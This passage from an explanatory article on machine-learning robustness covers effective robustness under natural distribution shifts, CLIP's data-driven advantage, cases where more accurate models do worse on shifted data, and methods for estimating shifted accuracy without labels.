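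A change with high effective robustness may still not be useful, because it might lower both standard and shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is shifted accuracy with the change minus shifted accuracy without it. Adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to fool it, shows why both measures are needed. On small variations between neighboring video frames, it gave models an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but it lowered ResNet-50 models' accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points.

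Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used methods meant to improve robustness. Most of these methods gave little or no effective robustness to natural shifts, and robustness to synthetic corruption was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but it did not help consistently. One model trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had an effective robustness of +1.1 points, while another trained on the same collection had −0.2.

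The way researchers choose shifted images can also make the relationship between benchmark accuracy and accuracy on those images nonlinear. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while among stronger models, accuracy on ImageNet-A rises steeply with benchmark accuracy, so a single straight line does not fit both groups.

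### Models trained on different data

Effective robustness assumes that the original test set resembles every model's training data. CLIP, a type of model that OpenAI introduced in 2021, breaks this assumption. It learns from pairs of images and captions and can classify an image by comparing it with the class names, without training on ImageNet. CLIP models lie well above the line for ImageNet classifiers.

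The size of their training sets does not explain this advantage. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), training on a random subset of the same data changed accuracy but not effective robustness. The source of the data matters more. According to *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), CLIP models trained on large web collections are robust to ImageNet shifts, while those trained on ImageNet-Captions are not.

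Part of the apparent advantage comes from the choice of original test set. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the original test set, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the original test set was drawn from YFCC. A model tends to score lower on a test set unlike its training data, so the line predicts a lower shifted accuracy, which the model easily exceeds.

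Shi and colleagues solve this by predicting shifted accuracy from two test sets, one for each source of training data. If *x* and *y* are a model's accuracies on the two sets, the prediction is

logit β(*x*, *y*) = *w*₁ logit(*x*) + *w*₂ logit(*y*) + *b*

which is a plane instead of a line. They tried this on 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or both. When they used only CIFAR-10 as the original test set, the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2. With both test sets, this fell to 0.6 points, and the average prediction error for all the models fell from 2.2 to 1.0 points. The advantage of CLIP-like models over ImageNet models also shrank under this method.

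The correction doesn't lower CLIP's accuracy on shifted images, and users can still benefit from that accuracy. But it suggests that much of the advantage comes from what the models saw in training. A model that has already seen many sketches, for example, doesn't face much of a shift when tested on them. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) supports this explanation. Changing CLIP's training images altered its effective robustness on sketches and artistic renditions but barely affected it on natural photographs, which the researchers' filter had left in the training data.

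Fine-tuning, which continues a pretrained model's training on the new task, can return the model to the ordinary line. Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet models applied directly to CIFAR-10 fell on a separate line, with a smaller drop in accuracy. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, they fell on the same line as models trained only on CIFAR-10. On the wildlife photographs, fine-tuned models stayed on a separate line, possibly because training on ImageNet's varied camera angles helped them with unfamiliar camera traps.

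### When more accurate models do worse

A benchmark can reward a cue that later becomes misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tumor's appearance gives the right diagnosis 85% of the time at every hospital. The stain's color gives it 95% of the time at the original hospitals but only 30% at a new one. A model that relies on color for a share *s* of slides, chosen at random, and on the tumor's appearance for the rest has these accuracies:

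original accuracy = 85% + 10% × *s*

shifted accuracy = 85% − 55% × *s*

Each point that the model gains on the original test set by relying more on color costs it 5.5 points at the new hospital.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for such reversals in Camelyon17. They retrained only the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks, for one to ten passes through the data and with ten random seeds, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly every network, as training went on, higher original accuracy went with lower accuracy at the new hospital. The differences in original accuracy were small, so they also trained sets of models with a penalty that pushed the models in each set to rely on different features. These models covered a much wider range of original accuracy, and the inverse relationship became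 obvious.

Pooling models can hide cases where robustness falls as accuracy rises. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only models trained for ten passes, the falling patterns turned into a vertical line. An earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues had found a vertical line too and reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Teney and colleagues add the falling line to the four patterns described in that study.

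| Shifted accuracy plotted against original accuracy | Likely cause | Effect of choosing the model with the highest original accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | The shift is mild | Usually also picks the best model for the shifted data |
| Vertical line | Several cues work equally well on the original data, but not all survive the shift | Cannot separate good models from bad ones |
| Flat line at low shifted accuracy | The shift is too severe for learning to carry over | Makes no difference |
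| No clear trend | Several cues work, and models also differ in how well they learn the task | Gives little guidance |
| Falling line | A cue that helps on the original data misleads on the shifted data | Picks a worse model |

In four of five other datasets, Teney and colleagues found that accuracy on shifted data fell, to varying degrees, as benchmark accuracy rose. They also found this pattern in earlier work on language, on three benchmarks that test whether one sentence follows from another. Those benchmarks have severe shifts and known problems with shortcuts in the training data. On question answering with milder shifts, more accurate models did better on the shifted items.

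Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) find in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that errors in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can also be enough to make the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative.

These reversals make it risky to choose a model by original accuracy when the new data come from another hospital or another source with its own practices. A developer who expects such a shift should keep several versions from different stages of training and compare them on labeled data from a source not used to train any of them. The reversals do not refute the rising lines in replicated datasets, where the researchers tried to keep the same cues useful.

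### Accuracy and other kinds of reliability

Robustness to natural shifts is only one property that users may need. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, scored more than 500 models on five properties:

- accuracy on data like the training data
- robustness to shifts, measured as a ratio
- robustness to adversarial attacks
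- calibration
- ability to recognize inputs unrelated to the task

The models worked on three tasks, which were identifying animals, classifying land use from satellite images and detecting breast cancer in Camelyon17.

The researchers divided the models into seven groups by training method, subtracted each group's average from its models' scores, and calculated R² between each pair of measures. Most values were below 0.2. Between original accuracy and robustness to shifts, R² was 0.02 for animals, 0.03 for land use and 0.07 for cancer. Within a group, a model's original accuracy was therefore almost no help in predicting what share of that accuracy it would keep under a shift.

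When Corso and colleagues plotted shifted accuracy itself, it rose with original accuracy in two of the three tasks, as Miller and colleagues found. The two papers appear to conflict because Corso and colleagues' robustness score divides shifted accuracy by original accuracy, which removes much of the shared trend. A more accurate model can therefore be more accurate after the shift without keeping a larger share of its accuracy.

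Subtracting the group averages also hides any improvement shared by a whole group. Fine-tuning pretrained models produced such an improvement on the animal task, raising robustness to shifts, calibration and the detection of unrelated inputs. CSET, a Georgetown University research center that funded the study, writes in its summary that pretraining improved all the reliability metrics while slightly reducing original accuracy. The paper's results are less positive for the cancer task, where low adversarial robustness lowered the fine-tuned models' overall scores.

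Most other changes improved one property at a time. Adversarial training raised adversarial robustness but slightly lowered original accuracy. Temperature scaling generally improved calibration and could not affect accuracy, because it rescales a model's confidence without changing its answers. Because the properties are only weakly linked, developers can often fix one without damaging the others. But a property that nobody measures could fall anywhere in a wide range, and CSET warns regulators against using a single test for reliability.

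All three tasks involve images, and the researchers did not tune each method fully. Stronger relations might appear among models with a wider range of scores.

### Evidence from 2026

In recent image models, accuracy gains still carry over to mild shifts in the data. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, trained ConvNeXt, a standard image network, and a version whose structure handles quarter-turn rotations, both from scratch. The new version led by 15.2 points on pet photographs and 15.3 on dog photographs from another country, by 1.8 points on tissue images and 2.3 on tissue from other hospitals, and by 2.7 points on scenes and 1.5 on scenes from another dataset. Three comparisons between two models cannot establish a linear relationship, but the more accurate model stayed ahead on the shifted data each time.

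For language models and agents, the 2026 results also depend on what robustness means. More accurate models generally did better across the reworded questions of Humanity's First Exam too, but in Rabanser and colleagues' tests of agents, reliability lagged behind accuracy.

Effective robustness is harder to calculate for language models. It requires many comparable models and a test set that resembles their training data, but companies rarely disclose that data. Contamination also inflates accuracy on the original set, so the line predicts accuracy that is too high on the new items. A negative residual can therefore come from memorization instead of fragility.

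### Predicting shifted accuracy without labels

A developer often has plenty of inputs from a new setting but no correct answers for them. Comparing two models' answers can still give a lower bound on their average error rate. If the models give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose they disagree on 240 of 1,000 unlabeled photographs. Together they have made at least 240 errors in 2,000 answers, so their average error rate is at least 12%. It could be far higher, because they may also have made the same mistakes.

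To get an estimate instead of a lower bound, the developer can fit a line to agreement:

1. Take many pairs of models and measure how often each pair agrees on the original data and on the shifted data.
2. Transform both rates with the logit or probit and fit a line through the pairs.
3. Measure one model's accuracy on the labeled original data.
4. Put this accuracy into the line for agreement and read off an estimate of shifted accuracy.

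For example, suppose pairs of models that agree on 90% of the original photographs agree on 77% of the shifted ones, and pairs that agree on 70% of the originals agree on 52%. This gives the invented line used earlier, with *w* = 0.84 and *b* = −0.63. An original accuracy of 95% has a logit of 2.94. The line maps this to a logit of 1.84, or about 86% accuracy on the shifted photographs.

The last step assumes that accuracy follows the same line as agreement, which cannot be checked with unlabeled data. If the models all rely on the same stain color, they may all make the same wrong diagnosis at a new hospital, and their agreement would stay high even though their accuracy fell sharply.

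The method also fails when accuracy follows no line. In Camelyon17, models with 95% original accuracy scored anywhere from 50% to 95% at the new hospital, but the line would give them all the same estimate. Disagreement is still a useful warning here, because a model with 95% accuracy and one with 50% must disagree on at least 45% of the images, though this does not show which one is failing. Mixing models trained on different data is also a problem, because such models tend to make different mistakes and so can agree less often than similar models without being less accurate.

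A model's average confidence can also be used to estimate its accuracy on shifted data, if the model is calibrated on that data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested whether calibration survives a shift. Older image models were overconfident, and became more so on new ImageNet photographs, so this estimate would be too high. Newer models such as ConvNeXt were underconfident on the original photographs. Their calibration error fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points on the new ones, because a shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offset their underconfidence.

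That cancellation depends on the newer models being underconfident on the original data. Correcting this underconfidence with temperature scaling could make calibration worse after a severe shift. For one of the models, EVA, it increased the calibration error by 3.4 points under the strongest synthetic corruption.

Results on one shift also can't reliably replace labels for another. Corso and colleagues found that accuracy on the original data predicted accuracy on a shifted dataset better than accuracy on another shifted dataset did. Wei and colleagues tried to use classifiers' responses to synthetic corruption to predict how well they would recognize re-photographed images. Linking each corrupted image to its original helped only in some cases, depending on what they were predicting and which simpler method they compared it with.

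A developer can check any of these estimates with a small labeled sample. If the line predicts 86% accuracy and the developer labels 200 randomly chosen photographs from the new setting, the margin of error is about 5 points. A measured accuracy of 60% would show that the prediction was wrong, and the 80 misclassified photographs could help the developer find out why.
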